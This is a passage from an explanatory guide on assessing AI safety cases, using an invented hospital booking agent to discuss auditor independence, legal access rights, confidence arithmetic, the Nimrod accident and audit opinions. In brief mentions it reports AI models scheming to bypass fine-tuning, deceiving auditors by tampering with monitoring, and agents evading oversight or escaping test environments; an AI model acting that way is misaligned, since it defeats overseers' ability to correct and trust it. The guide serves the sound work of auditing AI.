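In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an economist of AI, thinks that a market in auditors will fail even if each auditor is licensed. Scholl compares it to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings were small and distant, while honest ratings lost them business immediately. Assigning agencies at random would stop banks from shopping around, but it would also remove the competition that supporters of such a market expect to improve auditors' methods.

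Scholl criticises a proposal that lets developers choose among licensed auditors and gives them some protection from liability if they pass. His objection is strongest when the auditor issues a certificate, because certificates look much alike whoever issued them. It is weaker when the auditor writes a detailed report, because readers can see which questions a lenient auditor left out.

Even an unpaid inspector may soften a finding to keep the supplier's permission to return. As well as checking who funds an inspector, the officer should look for other ties to the supplier, including other contracts, a hope of future work and former colleagues on its staff.

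The booking agent's customers could avoid part of the problem by hiring the inspector themselves. If an inspection costs £40,000, for example, and 200 hospitals share the bill, each pays £200. The supplier would still have to let the inspector in, but couldn't choose a more lenient one. It would also face one inspection instead of 200, which is a reasonable offer if it objects to the burden.

### Rights of access in European law

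All the inspections so far took place because a company agreed to them. The EU's AI Act gives some inspectors legal rights of access, but each is narrower than it first appears.

Notified bodies are organisations that European governments designate to assess products before sale. Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, a notified body that assesses a high-risk AI system gets full access to its training and test data, so far as the assessment requires. It can also demand access to the model itself, including its parameters, but only if this is necessary, every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient, and it gives its reasons. Makers of many high-risk systems may assess themselves without a notified body. These rules are not yet in force. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

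Article 92 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2026. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to judge whether the developer complies with the Act when the information collected from the developer isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

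The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter commits the companies that sign it to having adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. The company selects the evaluators, so the Code gives no outsider a right of access. Outside Europe, Illinois has passed a law requiring annual third-party audits of large developers.

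None of these provisions lets a customer look inside a product. A notified body could one day examine the dose checker if it is sold in the EU as a medical device, and the Commission could examine the language model that the booking agent runs on. Neither would have reason to read the mapping between the agent's fields and one hospital's records. The hospital can get an inspector access to that mapping only by contract.

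### An inspector for the booking agent

The fifth and sixth claims in the agent's safety case, about the schema mapping and the incident log, are the best suited to an inspector.

To check the mapping, the inspector can ask the hospital for a list of every value its records system permits, then look up each one and note what it maps to. For 60 allergy codes, this means checking 60 lines, and an error such as "not yet asked" becoming "none" should be easy to spot. The inspector has to use this hospital's mapping, because another hospital's records may have different codes. The report should give the mapping file's cryptographic hash so that the officer can later confirm that the live service uses the same mapping.

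An inspector who compares the log with other hospitals' lists of incidents can also estimate how much is missing from both. Suppose the log contains 40 incidents from the past year, the hospitals recorded 30 of their own, and 24 appear on both lists. The log caught 24 of the hospitals' 30, or 80%, so if it caught the same share of all incidents,

total incidents ≈ (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

and the log lacks about ten, including about four that neither list contains. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, whereas a dramatic incident is more likely to end up on both, which makes the estimate too low. An urgent referral that quietly became routine may be on neither.

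If all 30 had been in the log, the officer would have had good but limited evidence. If an officer draws 59 incidents at random from customers' reports and finds them all in the log, the same arithmetic as for checking sites supports a claim that the log is missing fewer than 5% of the incidents customers report. The supplier could reasonably make that claim instead of promising a complete log.

The officer might put these questions to the inspector about the mapping:

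- Did you read the mapping file yourself, or did the supplier describe it or demonstrate it?
- Was it our hospital's mapping, and what are its date and hash?
- Did you check every permitted value, including blanks, and what happens to a value that isn't on the list?

And about the log:

- What counts as an incident, and does an error that a safeguard stopped count?
- Which other records did you compare with the log, and who chose the sample?
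- Which support staff did you interview, who selected them, and was a manager present?
- How many incidents were missing, and if the supplier says it has corrected the problem, did you check?

The remaining questions apply to both claims:

- What did you ask for and not receive, and what reason did the supplier give?
- What did the supplier remove from your report, and does any of it affect a conclusion?
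- Which of your statements rest only on the supplier's word?
- Who chose you, who paid you, and what other work do you do for the supplier?
- Could the supplier have stopped you from publishing?

An inspector who has done the work can answer most of these in an hour. If the supplier's agreement forbids an answer, the inspector should be able to say so, and the officer can record the point as unchecked. Suppose the inspector read the mapping, but the supplier withheld its support tickets and offered a signed letter saying the log is complete. The officer could then accept the fifth claim for the version the inspector saw. The sixth claim would still depend on the supplier's word, and the letter would mainly be useful later, if an unlogged incident was discovered and the hospital wanted to hold the supplier responsible.

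## Weighing incomplete evidence as a whole

The clinical safety officer now has some evidence about each of the booking agent's six claims, but its quality varies widely. A script has tried every forbidden change to the hospital's database, but the only evidence that the incident log is complete is a signed letter from the supplier. The officer can't average these findings, because patients can be harmed if even one of the claims is false.

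### Keeping a list of doubts

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. For example, the test account may have different settings from the live service. The test results could then be accurate while the claim about the live service is false. A reviewer can deal with defeaters in five steps:

1. For each claim and each piece of evidence, write down how it could be wrong.
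2. Note what information would settle the doubt, and who holds it.
3. Try to settle it, then mark it as answered, accepted as remaining risk, or impossible to examine.
4. Ask someone else to attack the answers, which may have defeaters of their own.
5. List the doubts that nobody could examine on the first page of the review.

| Defeater | What the officer found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account might be able to change other tables | All 1,197 forbidden attempts failed | Answered |
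| An untried kind of letter might lose its urgent flag | A database rule catches this if the referral record also shows the urgency | Accepted as remaining risk |
| Support staff might close complaints without logging them | The supplier withholds the support tickets | Impossible to examine |

The people who wrote the case are badly placed to find its defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares them to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side. The paper recommends three rounds of criticism, by the team, by colleagues who didn't work on the case and by outsiders. It cites an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

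A reviewer also needs limits on how much doubt to accept. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) would not accept any doubt that is serious by itself, and would accept minor doubts only in manageable numbers. Ten might be tolerable, but 100 would not. Feakins and colleagues add that each remaining risk needs an owner, who decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

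Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging such cases. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a completed case records the defeaters, or doubts, to which it has responded, so the case is unfinished if the supplier's refusal leaves one open. That defeater doesn't qualify as an accepted risk either. Accepting a risk means estimating how likely it is and how much harm it could do, and the officer can't estimate how many complaints the supplier's staff leave out of the log.

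### What further information could change

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, sets a demanding standard for when reviewers can stop looking for problems. They should have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their verdict or, more realistically, that they can't imagine any that would.

He explains the standard with an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes that is the time. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. An officer who approves the agent based on tests of a different configuration could also be right only by luck, because those tests give no reason to think the agent is safe.

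The hospital can't fully meet this standard while the supplier withholds anything important. The officer can easily imagine a line in the hidden system prompt that would change the verdict, such as an instruction to double-book clinics in January, which tests in June would miss. But the standard helps the officer decide which hidden material to pursue. The database enforces the limit on the appointments table whatever the prompt says, so the officer doesn't need to see the prompt to check that claim.

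Rushby also objects to arguments in which the evidence merely "suggests" the claim. Such an argument lacks a premise it needs to be complete. If the reviewers knew the premise, they would have added it, so they can't know how much doubt the gap should cause. He would rather state the premise as a claim and look for evidence of it. In the case for the booking agent, one such premise is that the tested configuration is the one in use.

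### Adding up ten claims

Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If the reviewer doesn't know whether the claims are independent, the cautious method is to add up the doubts about each one. Ten claims with 5% doubt each give a total of 50%, so the reviewer can be sure of only 50% confidence in the whole case. At the other extreme, all ten claims might fail in the same circumstances, and the confidence would then be 95%.

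To be 95% confident in the whole case, the reviewer would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim. Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, and each needed 99.3% confidence. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures, particularly for judgements about the future.

Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed both calculations for Assurance 2.0 but no longer recommend them for general use, because the results fall as the argument grows and take little account of how its claims fit together. In one of their examples, three claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. If all three must be true and nobody knows how the doubts are related, the combined confidence is at least 55%. If each claim is an independent reason to believe the same conclusion, confidence in that conclusion is 99.7%. The reviewer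 therefore has to work out how the claims are related before combining their confidences.

### Two lines of evidence and a shared assumption

Separate lines of evidence for one claim can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose the officer's tests leave a 5% doubt about the agent's error rate, and the supplier's tests, which used different letters and different judges, leave a 10% doubt. If the doubts are independent, the doubt that remains is

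5% × 10% = 0.5%

Both sets of tests assume, though, that the tested configuration is the one in use. If the officer has a 5% doubt about that, and counts both sets as worthless if it is false, the confidence becomes

99.5% × 95% ≈ 94.5%

The total doubt is therefore about 5.5%, or 11 times the doubt that the two lines seemed to leave. A third independent line with a 10% doubt would reduce the total only to about 5.0%, while halving the doubt about the configuration, perhaps with a signed hash from the live service, would reduce it to about 3.0%. If the officer has one week left, getting the hash is clearly the better use of it.

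The two lines of evidence may also share weaknesses that nobody has noticed. If everything that would defeat the officer's tests would also defeat the supplier's, the second line adds nothing and the doubt stays at 5%, even before the officer considers the configuration.

In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) compare an argument with two "legs", or lines of reasoning, to a safety system with two different versions of a program. People expect two legs to give more confidence than one, just as they expect the pair of programs to be more reliable than either alone. The comparison is also a reason for caution, given how often the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together.

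Littlewood and Wright studied an argument that combined testing with mathematical verification. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which judgements depend on which others, with a probability for each dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt the approach to a single line of testing. In their example, which uses invented probabilities, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. One reason incorrect programs pass is that the program and the standard for judging its tests come from the same specification, so an error in the specification can affect both. If the testers first check that the specification is good enough to test against, the share of incorrect programs that pass falls to 13%. A hospital could easily have the same problem. If the supplier trained the agent on an outdated guide to the clinics and the booking clerk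 judges its bookings from that guide, the clerk will mark some of its errors as correct.

Confidence in the case also affects the estimate of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

overall risk = P(case right) × risk if right + P(case wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the agent makes one serious error in 10,000 writes if the safety case is right, and one in 100 if it is wrong. If there is a 5.5% chance that the case is wrong, the overall rate is about one in 1,550, more than six times the rate the supplier claims. About 85% of that risk comes from the chance that the case is wrong. Halving the error rate that applies if the case is right would therefore reduce the overall rate by only about 7%.

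### Arguments over the numbers

These calculations need starting figures, which usually come from someone's judgement. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 ways of calculating confidence and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The methods' inventors had mostly presented an example with a plausible answer, without running an experiment or checking the method against past cases.

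Graydon and Holloway also altered the published examples until the answers became absurd. When they gave a case 19 strong claims and one very weak one, several methods still produced high confidence in the whole. With one method, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because they calculate nothing until the argument is logically sound and reviewers have dealt with its defeaters. They would reject the very weak claim before any strong ones could outweigh it. They also multiply by their confidence in the list of hazards, so if the list is almost worthless, they end up with almost no confidence in the system. In slides from NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield says the numbers are for exploring assessments and trade-offs, not for delivering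 a verdict.

Figures can do harm, but words can also mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about a seal in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways.

Their reply addresses the absurd examples but not the lack of evidence, since they also support their method with worked examples and no trial. So the officer has good reason to use the arithmetic when choosing between another round of tests and a signed hash, but much less reason to sign a statement of 94.5% confidence.

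Barrett and colleagues tried to make the starting figures less dependent on individual judgement. They asked 50 copies of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a probability, then showed them a summary of the answers and repeated the question, for up to five rounds. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the results were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They also used the method to estimate the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was a real problem. The estimates for seven of them ranged from 62% to 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a model would scheme and bypass fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), was 19%.

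Ten repeat runs gave similar figures, which is partly why Barrett and colleagues value the method. However, the runs could all repeat the same mistake. All 50 "experts" were copies of one model, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent people. The copies were also assessing defeaters in a published template, not in a developer's finished case. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are hard to obtain, but that trying to obtain them can improve a safety case by making its authors look for weaknesses.

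Feakins and colleagues, who cite this work as something to build on, expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier models, and they accept careful arguments in words. They worry more about "paper safety", in which an AI safety case merely confirms what the organisation had already decided. To avoid this, they want developers to start by identifying what could cause harm, then remove or reduce each hazard and keep a log of what remains.

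Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair description of the ideal, but safety cases can fall far short of it, as the one for a British military aircraft did.

### The Nimrod safety case

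On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005 had missed this danger.

In his 2009 review of the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the underlying design flaws. The people involved had wasted it because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was "safe anyway". They treated the safety case as paperwork.

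When BAE Systems presented its work as finished in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified". The company did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence, whose own team failed to notice. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, accepted the work without properly checking it. The Ministry therefore had a thick set of documents and an independent endorsement, even though most of the hazards were unresolved.

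The Nimrod's long service was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The aircraft entered service in 1969 but gained in-flight refuelling only in 1982, so its first 13 years were no evidence that such refuelling was safe. The booking agent's supplier could make the same mistake if it cited years of routine appointments as evidence that the agent handles cancer referrals safely.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would concentrate on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry considered and rejected the idea. A reviewer can still get some of the benefit by counting the unresolved entries in the supplier's hazard log before reading the argument. The reviewer should also pick ten "closed" entries at random and ask for the evidence that closed them. If 30% of the closed entries have no such evidence, a sample of ten has a 97% chance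 of including at least one of them.

### When the supplier withholds evidence

A more careful customer could have read BAE Systems' list of open hazards, but the booking agent's supplier won't show some of its records. The officer could treat a refusal as neutral, treat it as a sign that the evidence is bad, or judge it by the supplier's reason.

If the officer treats the refusal as neutral, it doesn't change their opinion. This is reasonable if the supplier refuses such requests from everyone, whatever the records contain. But if refusals never count against a supplier, it can release its good results and withhold its bad ones.

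Treating a refusal as adverse removes that advantage. A supplier with a faultless schema mapping would gain by showing it, so a refusal suggests a fault. How strongly depends on how often good and bad suppliers refuse. Suppose 90 of 100 suppliers have a correct mapping and half of these refuse to show it, while nine of the ten with a faulty mapping refuse. Of the 54 suppliers that refuse, 45 have a correct mapping. The officer's confidence that the mapping is correct should therefore fall from 90% to 83%, which is a meaningful drop but far from proof of a fault. It should fall less if the suppliers with faulty mappings don't know about the faults. Treating every refusal as adverse would also penalise a supplier that cannot legally share patients' records.

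The supplier's reason for keeping its mapping secret can help the officer decide how far to trust the supplier's other statements, but it isn't evidence of safety. Even if the reason is excellent, the officer still doesn't know whether allergy codes arrive correctly, so the claim that they do remains unsupported.

To find out whether the reason is genuine, the officer can offer a substitute that would meet it:

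| Reason for refusing | Substitute the officer can offer |
|---|---|
| It is a trade secret | An inspector reads it at the supplier's office and takes no copy |
| It would help attackers | The same inspector reads it and keeps the details out of the report |
| It contains patients' data | The supplier removes the names first |
| It would take too much staff time | The officer picks a small random sample |

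If the supplier accepts the substitute, the officer gets usable evidence and has no reason to hold the original refusal against it. If the supplier also refuses the substitute, its stated reason no longer explains its behaviour, and the officer should treat the refusal as adverse. The same applies if it gives no reason. The nuclear regulator's two-part test is similar in that an operator who can't obtain the code must make up for it with other checks, however good the maker's reason.

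The supplier may also reply that the record doesn't exist, for example because nobody tested the agent on blank allergy fields. In that case the supplier has withheld nothing, and the officer has learned that a test is missing.

Suppose the supplier calls its prompts, routing rules and schema mapping trade secrets, and lets an inspector read them but not the officer. It shows no one its model weights, and its contracts with other hospitals prevent it from sharing their release records. It also withholds its support tickets because they contain patients' data, and still refuses when the inspector asks for copies without names.

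| Claim | Withheld from the officer | How to treat the refusal | What the officer can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Error rate | Prompts and routing rules | Neutral, since the inspector read them | The hospital's own tests and samples of live bookings |
| 2. Rare inputs | Model weights | Neutral, since nobody could read the answer in them | Results for a stated list of odd inputs, and nothing beyond it |
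| 3. Same version everywhere | Other hospitals' release records | Neutral, if the contracts do forbid it | A signed hash for this hospital only |
| 4. Appointments table only | Prompts | Irrelevant, because the database enforces the limit | The test of the database permissions |
| 5. Schema mapping | The mapping | Neutral, since the inspector read it | The inspector's report, while the hash still matches |
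| 6. Complete log | Support tickets | Adverse, since the supplier also refused the substitute | Nothing from the supplier, including its signed letter |

The adverse finding about the log affects more than the sixth claim. If the supplier says it has fixed the fault affecting letters dated 29 February, the officer should now test such a letter instead of taking the supplier's word. If the supplier cites a year without incidents at other hospitals, the officer should give that no weight, because the figure comes from the same log.

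The officer can still compare the log with other hospitals' lists of incidents. If even one of those incidents is missing from the log, the officer would change the mark on this claim from "impossible to examine" to "false".

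## Setting the standard of evidence and wording the decision

The clinical safety officer has marked every doubt about the booking agent and now has to decide what to sign. Booking clerks and clinic managers will read the decision but see little of the evidence behind it. Readers of company accounts are in much the same position, so auditors use standard wording to state how sure they are and what they could not check.

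### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors sometimes check statements about things other than accounts, such as whether a company has obeyed a law. The international standard for this work, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), distinguishes two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively. A reviewer might write of the agent's schema mapping:

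> In our opinion, the mapping carries every permitted value correctly.

Limited assurance leaves a greater risk of error, and the auditor reports only whether anything suggested a problem:

> Based on the tests we ran, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the agent exceeds its claimed error rate.

A reviewer who had run only three tests could truthfully write the second sentence. The IAASB therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work done and state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable-assurance review. In a limited-assurance review, the reviewer typically checks fewer items and relies more on questions to staff.

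Neither definition includes a percentage. A clean run of 29,956 test writes supports the claimed error rate only if the agent will behave the same way in real use. An officer who doubts that it will should therefore offer only limited assurance about the rate, however long the test.

The standard also allows separate conclusions about separate parts, at different levels of assurance. The officer could give reasonable assurance that the agent's account can change only the appointments table, and limited assurance about the agent's error rate. The officer depends on the inspector's reading of the schema mapping. Under the same standard, an auditor who uses an expert remains solely responsible for the conclusion, so the officer is still responsible even after naming the inspector.

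### The four audit opinions

An auditor of accounts gives one of four opinions. The choice depends on whether a problem is material, meaning large enough to affect readers' decisions, and whether it is pervasive, which roughly means that it isn't confined to one part or that the part is a large share of the whole. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of an international standard, sets out the last three:

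| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | A comparable finding about the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | There is enough evidence, and it shows no material error | All six claims hold |
| Qualified | There is a material error or gap, but it isn't pervasive | The claims hold, except for the possible effects of incidents missing from the log |
| Adverse | There is enough evidence, and it shows material and pervasive errors | The agent loses urgent flags in every clinic |
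| Disclaimer | There is too little evidence, and the undetected errors could be material and pervasive | Nobody can confirm which version the hospital is running |

Not knowing the version is a pervasive gap because it undermines every test result. The missing support tickets would also be a pervasive gap if the officer had relied on the supplier's log for other claims. The officer gives the log no weight anywhere, so the gap affects only one claim.

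When a company's managers limit what an auditor can see, the auditor first asks them to lift the limit. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the company's board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, if the gap is pervasive, withdraws from the audit or disclaims an opinion. The officer could likewise write to the supplier's board, since a sales manager may have refused without asking anyone.

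Brundage and colleagues cite this standard to support drawing adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, but the standard is milder than that. Under it, an auditor who can't see the records reports a gap in the evidence rather than an error, although the refusal may affect how the auditor judges the risk of fraud.

The standard also requires a qualified opinion to use the words "except for", because phrases such as "subject to" are not clear or forceful enough. A clinic manager who sees "approved, subject to the comments below" may well stop reading at "approved".

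### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which, unlike the auditors' two levels, specify how much access and time a review of an AI company needs. Each AAL includes the access given at the one before.

| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with some internal information; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already available |
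| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, safety cases, samples of logs, interviews across departments; months at least | Negligence; favourable results picked from many; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything; several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
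| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams; continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They describe the costs as very uncertain, and the later dates depend on heavy investment.

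At the end of 2026, the dates look optimistic. In September, Charnock and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still tested models through an external interface and had no access to developers' live internal systems. The embedded assessments of the spring and summer went deeper, but none lasted more than three weeks. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI comes closest to AAL-2, but it covers only four claims and is still under way.

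AAL-3 seems out of reach by early 2027. It requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, but Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. AAL-4 depends on methods that researchers still have to develop, and even if they succeed, a company would have to admit several teams at once.

A reviewer can already use the levels to check whether a report's conclusion goes beyond what the evaluator's access can support. For example, three weeks of black-box access can't support a statement that a developer has no undisclosed models.

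### From consequences to evidence

*Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (ISA Working Group, 2016), written for independent safety assessors in Britain, bases the rigour of a review on the assessor's estimates of how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. The estimate of harm must not come from the safety case itself, because a case that wrongly put the risk close to zero would then get the lightest review.

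New technology, complexity and reused components all make errors more likely, and the booking agent has all three. Inexperienced developers can make mistakes through unfamiliarity, and experienced ones through complacency. The ISA Working Group adds that a lack of evidence at the depth the assessor needs is a weakness in the safety case and no reason to look less closely.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the stakes affect the confidence a reviewer needs. Let G be the benefit of using the system if its safety case is right, L the loss from using it if the case is wrong, and q the reviewer's confidence that the case is right. On average, using the system is worthwhile only if q × G is greater than (1 − q) × L, which means

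q > L / (L + G)

The reviewer needs more than 90% confidence if the possible loss is nine times the benefit, and more than 99.9% if it is 999 times the benefit. These figures can guide how strict to be, but reviewers should not copy them into a decision, because the benefit (G) and the loss (L) are both guesses.

Greater severity raises L directly. A missed overdose can kill a child, while a wrong physiotherapy booking usually wastes some of a patient's time. The dose checker therefore needs much stronger evidence than an agent that books only physiotherapy.

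When the officer needs the evidence depends on whether people can undo the harm. If a clerk can correct wrong bookings, the loss stops growing once someone notices the problem. Checking a sample every evening instead of every month could cut the loss to about a thirtieth. The officer can then sign for a short period and gather some of the evidence during it. Nobody can undo a fatal dose, so the officer needs the evidence for the dose checker before signing.

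The number of people exposed affects whether an inspection is worth its cost. Using the agent in 30 clinics instead of one multiplies both the benefit and the possible loss by about 30, so the required confidence stays the same, but the inspection costs no more. Suppose a £40,000 inspection would cut the chance of approving an unsafe agent from 5% to 2%. It is worth the money if an unsafe agent would cause a loss of more than about £1.3 million (£40,000 divided by 0.03). The loss could easily be that large across 200 hospitals, though it might never be in a single clinic.

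A supplier's incentive to mislead affects which evidence the officer can rely on. Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers have complete incident logs and will sign a letter saying so. If only two of the other 20 would sign such a letter falsely, a signed letter raises the officer's confidence in the log from 80% to 98%. If 16 of them would, the letter raises that confidence to only 83%. When a supplier has a lot to gain from a sale, the officer should look for evidence that the supplier can't shape, such as the hospital's own database test. AAL-2 would not be enough for a reviewer who suspects deliberate deception, because it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor.

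### Whether to sign without inside access

Some would say that nobody should sign off on a high-stakes system without seeing inside it. Charnock and colleagues don't state this as a rule, but they provide much of the case for it. They argue that outsiders can hardly scrutinise how a developer monitors and restricts its own AI agents without access like an employee's. In several recent incidents, agents evaded oversight or escaped their test environments before any outsider had properly examined those systems.

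A limited review can also do harm if people treat it as a full one. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent endorsement, which probably made it easier to stop looking for hazards.

The opposing view is that a limited review, in proportion to the risk, is better than none. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit by some standards in other fields, but consider it meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. Since AAL-3 isn't available yet, a reviewer who insists on it in practice refuses every system. Refusal has risks too, because the clerks and pharmacists who would do the work instead also make mistakes. A columnist in the Financial Express adds that a system that recommends restaurants needs less scrutiny than one that influences medical decisions, and that small firms can't afford the same compliance costs as technology giants.

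I think the disagreement depends on whether an outsider can observe or limit the worst failure. The hospital can limit what the booking agent does to its records, so inside access would add little to that part of the case. Nobody outside OpenAI can limit what a model does during training, and the harm could be large and permanent, so approving that safety case without inside access would provide very little assurance. Even inside access isn't sufficient, as the inspectors of Huawei's source code found.

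### What American law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

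The Act sets a loose standard of evidence. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, and explain every deviation. Auditors have long applied such standards to financial accounts but have very little experience applying them to frontier models.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also describes a standard of access, under which the auditor must receive reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, subject to reasonable security rules. Developers and auditors will probably argue about what "reasonably necessary" means. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to get the audit.

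These audits will check compliance. A developer must publish a framework with its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and then follow it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The Act is also about catastrophes. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so an auditor would have no reason to look for a lost allergy code.

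New York's RAISE Act covers developers of similar size and, like the Illinois law, gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. It doesn't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it sets no standard of evidence for audits and gives auditors no right of access. The same was true of California's frontier AI law when the firm compared the three states' laws in July.

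California's governor has since signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. They establish a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The article mentions no required level of assurance and no right of access under either law. A framework for audits does not by itself require anyone to be audited, and a reviewer shouldn't infer from these laws that an auditor has seen a model's internals.

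None of this gives the hospital a right to inspect the booking agent. From 2028 the officer may be able to read an Illinois audit of the company that developed the underlying model. The audit would mainly help the officer judge how that company manages its largest risks.

### The reviewer's five options

An auditor has to judge the accounts as they are, but the officer can also change how the hospital uses the system. That gives the officer five options.

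The simplest decision is to sign the case as written. This is right when the evidence supports every claim that matters for the stated use and the reviewer knows that the tested system is the one in use. The booking agent's case doesn't qualify, because nobody can rule out a rare input that changes its behaviour, and nobody has checked the log.

If the evidence is good for only part of the work, the officer can approve the system for that part alone. Something besides the decision itself should then enforce that limit. For example, if the officer approves only physiotherapy bookings, the database administrator should make the database reject the agent's bookings for every other clinic. Otherwise a busy manager could extend the agent's work to other clinics in an afternoon.

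Conditions and an expiry date suit evidence that is good today but may go out of date. Each condition needs someone to check it and a consequence if it isn't met. "The supplier must keep a complete log" is a poor condition because nobody at the hospital could tell whether the supplier had met it. "If the nightly signed hash doesn't arrive, clerks take over the bookings" is a good one. The expiry date is for changes that nobody anticipated, and it ensures that someone reviews the evidence even if nothing seems wrong.

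Declining to give an opinion is right when a gap could affect the whole case and the officer can't limit that effect. For example, the officer still hasn't seen the dose checker's list of settings, and a wrong threshold or unit of weight could make all 5,000 test results irrelevant to the ward. The officer should decline, name the missing settings, and offer to look again once the supplier provides them. Until then, pharmacists will check children's doses without the dose checker. The officer shouldn't soften the refusal by praising the test results. Auditors who disclaim an opinion on a set of accounts generally may not approve one part of them in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer.

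The officer should refuse if the evidence shows that the system is unsafe for the proposed use and no condition would make it safe enough. For instance, the live trial might show the agent regularly booking the wrong patients. Declining and refusing both keep a system out of the hospital, but another hospital that reads the decision needs to know whether the officer found a danger or couldn't tell whether the system was safe. The officer also shouldn't decline to avoid an argument with the supplier, just as an auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any material errors already found.

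### The decision on the booking agent

For the booking agent, the officer combines a narrower use with conditions and an expiry date. By now, the hospital has finished its tests and a supervised trial in the physiotherapy clinic, which makes about 100 bookings a week. The decision, like the rest of the example, is invented:
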